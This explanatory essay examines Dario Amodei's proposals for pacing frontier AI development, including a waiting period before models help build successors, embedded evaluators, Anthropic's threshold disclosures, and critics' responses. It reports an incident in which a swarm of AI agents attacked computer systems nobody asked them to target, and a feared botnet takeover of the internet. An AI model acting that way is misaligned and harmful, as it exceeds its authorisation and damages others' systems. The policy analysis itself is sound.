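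Amodei is less confident about economic growth, because it depends more on people and institutions. He calls 20% annual growth in developing countries a "dream scenario", and guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5–10 years. Clinical trials also take time. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for Covid in an unusually fast nine months, and Amodei thinks two months might have been enough. For most drugs, he blames much of the delay on weak effects that need large studies to detect, so more effective drugs should get through trials sooner.

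Some delays will remain even if the loop runs as fast as its chips allow. Favaro and Clark point out that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use. A faster loop would probably increase what scientists achieve in those 5–10 years more than it would shorten the wait. Amodei thinks AI might double the human lifespan in that time, but adds that nobody may be able to tell yet whether it has worked.

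## What Amodei thinks the loop requires for safety

Amodei wants the medical benefits of AI to arrive soon. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But in his September 2026 essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei asked AI companies to slow down, for two reasons. One was that AI's growing role in building AI could improve the systems faster than people learn to understand and control them. The other was the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident that summer, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

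Amodei thinks agents with the same flaws and greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within 6–12 months a swarm of such agents might take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The loop makes this worse. If safety researchers need a year to find and fix a flaw, and AI progress doubles in speed, models gain what would have been two years' worth of ability at the old pace, and the flaw ends up in a much more capable system. AI can speed up safety research too, so safety falls further behind only if capabilities research speeds up more. People may also lose track of how the models are made. Anthropic wrote in June that securing, monitoring and shaping AI systems would matter much more once they could build their own successors.

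### Why he changed his mind about slowing down

In 2023, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. Amodei thought this made little sense because he couldn't see what anyone would do with the time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of much deception or hacking. He compares studying their alignment (whether an AI does what people intend) to learning about human psychology from bacteria.

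By September 2026, researchers could study these problems in real systems. Amodei now thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spent it on alignment. By this reasoning, extra time helps most while models are advanced enough to show dangerous behaviour but too weak to do great harm with it, and nobody knows how long that period will last.

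Amodei (2026) still rejects a halt, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he thinks the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if he came to believe otherwise.

That last belief matters because some extra time may be enough if careful work can make powerful AI safe, but a slower race has the same outcome if nobody yet knows how to do it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts the belief more than he argues for it.

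### From three steps to a law

In the September essay, Amodei set out three steps, which need not happen in order. In the first, every frontier company would take in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access like that of employees. They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Amodei notes that some such agreements are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals. In the third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, to the extent that compliance can be verified.

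Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once. The others depend on other companies and governments, and in November Amodei proposed a US law for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises its five principles:

- **Risk assessment.** A company would assess the risks each time it starts to train a frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
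- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or testers they license, could block internal training as well as public release.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Frontier companies would have to admit them.
- **A speed limit.** A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
- **Pacing.** Above certain levels of capability, a company could not train or deploy a model without matching improvements in safety and security.

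The first two principles would extend regulation to models that a company never sells. This matters for the feedback loop because a company can use an unreleased model to help build the next one.

For pacing, Amodei also considered limiting the compute that companies may use for AI research. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), he is more enthusiastic about blocking models that lack safeguards, because this rewards companies for making safer technology. A compute cap would slow both careful and careless companies, but an inspector could check it by counting chips. Blocking unsafe models requires a way to test whether a model is safe.

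Amodei wants the federal law to be mainly a minimum, so that states can go further in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with the law.

### What a waiting period would do

The speed limit is the proposal aimed most directly at the loop. Amodei points out that using AI to improve AI ranges from routine jobs, such as writing code that filters data, to full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic has used models for the routine jobs for years. In November, Amodei wrote that AI was not yet capable of full recursive self-improvement but might be soon, and that it would be dangerous for any company to try it.

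He wants the law to take a position between these extremes by requiring a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. During that time, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. Parekh reports that work on safety and security is exempt.

Suppose a lab takes 90 days to get from one model to the next, with its newest model helping throughout. If research stopped during a 60-day wait, the cycle would lengthen to 150 days. In practice, researchers would keep working with the previous model. If they worked 80% as fast with it, they would do 48 days' worth of work in that time, and the wait would add only 12 days to the cycle. The table uses these invented figures.

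| Waiting period | Increase in a 90-day cycle if research stops | Increase if older models let research continue at 80% of the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 16% | 3% |
| 60 days | 67% | 13% |
| 90 days | 100% | 20% |

The wait would matter more if the loop got faster. If each new model were much better than the previous one, the previous one would be a poorer substitute. However quickly AI worked, a chain in which each model helps to build the next could produce at most six models a year with a 60-day wait, or 26 with a 14-day wait. The rule therefore does little at the present pace but could prevent an extreme acceleration, which fits Amodei's comparison with a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

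Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the idea in a simulation by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because older models continued the research and were only slightly behind. Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposal would not gain the year or two that Amodei wants. The figures depend on the simulation's assumptions, but the reason for the small delay would apply to any lab that keeps its older models running.

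Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, reaches a similar conclusion with simpler arithmetic in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes that humanity loses control after six more generations of Claude and that no progress happens during the waits. Six waits of 14 days then add 84 days. The legal minimum of 60 days would add almost a year, and 90 days would add about a year and a half. So even Amodei's longer waits would reach his own target only if research stopped during them, which his proposal does not require.

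Amodei replies that the 14-day wait is an experiment and may get longer. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters story, reports his view that even a short wait prevents a new model from starting work on the next generation immediately. This gives evaluators a chance to find a problem first, and two weeks may be useful for that. It is a much smaller benefit than the time for alignment research he called for in September.

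Two details could weaken the rule further. A company might make many small improvements, none of which counts as a significantly more capable model. The exemption for safety also requires a clear line between safety research and capability research, but some work is both. For example, a method that makes an agent follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better research assistant.

### What Anthropic has done without a law

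Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next models by at least six weeks, from November to January at the earliest. It wants the time to improve alignment and to protect the models' weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy a model. Amodei wrote that no incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes his argument that six weeks is "very substantial" when the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

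Separately, the company paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse. It had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

The staff moves may slow the loop more directly. Anthropic had already transferred dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that more than 100 others were moving too, including several senior leaders. People who leave capability research no longer speed it up, and they can use the time a delay provides to work on safety. How much this slows Anthropic depends on how much of their old work Claude can do.

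Anthropic also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, and Parekh notes that the company's own models found many of them. The outside evaluators now working inside the company include METR, SecureBio and Accenture, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic can still reverse all of these measures, which Parekh describes as experiments, not permanent commitments.

### The threshold for doubled progress

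Anthropic already had a rule intended to warn of the loop. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards apply when its models reach certain capability thresholds, and one threshold concerns AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, with the company observing or expecting two years' worth in one. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

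In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic put itself below a doubling, but it was less certain in the unpublished version. There, according to Brinsa, it wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", although it thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low.

METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not, so the two organisations largely agreed on the facts. METR's main complaint was that the public version understated the acceleration. "Less than two" does give readers the wrong impression when the estimate is just under two and the uncertainty is large.

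Anthropic then changed its position in documents for investors in its stock market flotation. On 2 November it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and acknowledged that in the past it had noticed such an acceleration only afterwards. On 10 November it wrote that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. On 9 November it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's overall direction.

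Counting expected progress makes sense because benchmark results show an acceleration only after the research behind it has happened. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's decision, since the company did not publish the forecasts behind it or say which future models it had in mind.

Meeting the threshold brings more oversight, but Zinner does not list a slowdown among the measures. Anthropic plans to record critical development work and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff or other AI systems. It also plans systematic alignment tests and risk reports with outside review. Its policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but the company says it cannot commit to following them alone.

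### Can Anthropic be trusted to set the pace?

Critics see a contradiction between Anthropic's calls for restraint and its speed. On 5 November, AP (2026) reported METR's finding that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's IPO filing as making "closing the loop" its core business plan because it expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. When Anthropic suggested a global slowdown mechanism in June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that the call wasn't genuine and that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. On the day the company's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters, demanding a ban on recursive self-improvement.

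Amodei's defence is a strategy he calls the "Race to the Top", in which a successful company that behaves responsibly puts pressure on others to copy it. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

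There is some evidence for the first half of this. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) records that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered the September essay by promising embedded evaluators too. It is harder to show that this outweighs how much a strong competitor speeds everyone up. Mowshowitz objects that if even the best company's safety is inadequate, pulling others up to its level does little to make up for a faster race. He also notes that a company can set an example from second place, which Amodei concedes.

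Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, believes Amodei is sincere but doesn't think sincerity is enough. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that every proposal in the September essay benefits Anthropic, because the government would require its rivals to adopt testing that Anthropic already does. He also observes that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone the flotation.

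The November proposals are less convenient for Anthropic because they would make it wait at least four times as long as it does now, allow stricter state laws and leave it open to lawsuits. But they would bind its competitors equally, so Anthropic could slow down without losing its lead, which Amodei presents as a strength of coordinated pacing. A rule can suit Anthropic and still make AI safer, so the company's interest is more a reason to examine the details than to reject the rule.

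Karpf also objects that companies should not police themselves. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors are effective because governments require them and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators who earn a fraction of what the staff around them earn may eventually apply for jobs at the company they assess. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at the energy company Enron.

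Amodei's second essay partly answers this by calling for mandatory evaluators and for testers who can block a model. Until such a law exists, Karpf's criticism applies to what Anthropic has now. METR publicly disputed the company's risk report, which shows some independence. But METR also had to let Anthropic remove most of its best evidence, and it cannot order the company to stop anything.

### Rivals and China

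Häggström thinks Anthropic must do more to slow down on its own. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do, and he supports a position known as SURA, "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". The education writer Stephen Downes, in a comment on Amodei's September essay, reports Anthropic's counterargument that a pause by one lab would change which lab is ahead without starting the wider deliberation that society needs.

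Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a prisoner's dilemma in which all the labs might prefer a slower race, but each fears being the only one to slow down. A law that bound all the labs could solve this within the United States, but it would not bind China.

Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that the leading US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. In Gould and Bostock's simulation, a 60-day waiting period causes a delay of about four months, or a third to two thirds of that lead. A delay of a year or two, which Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk, would erase the lead unless China slowed down as well.

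Amodei wants to slow China with tighter controls on exports of advanced chips, and he also wants talks on safety. He argues that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. The controls would have to widen that lead by months to make up for the longer delay. They are therefore as important to his plan as the waiting period, and the plan depends on decisions in Washington and Beijing that Anthropic does not control.
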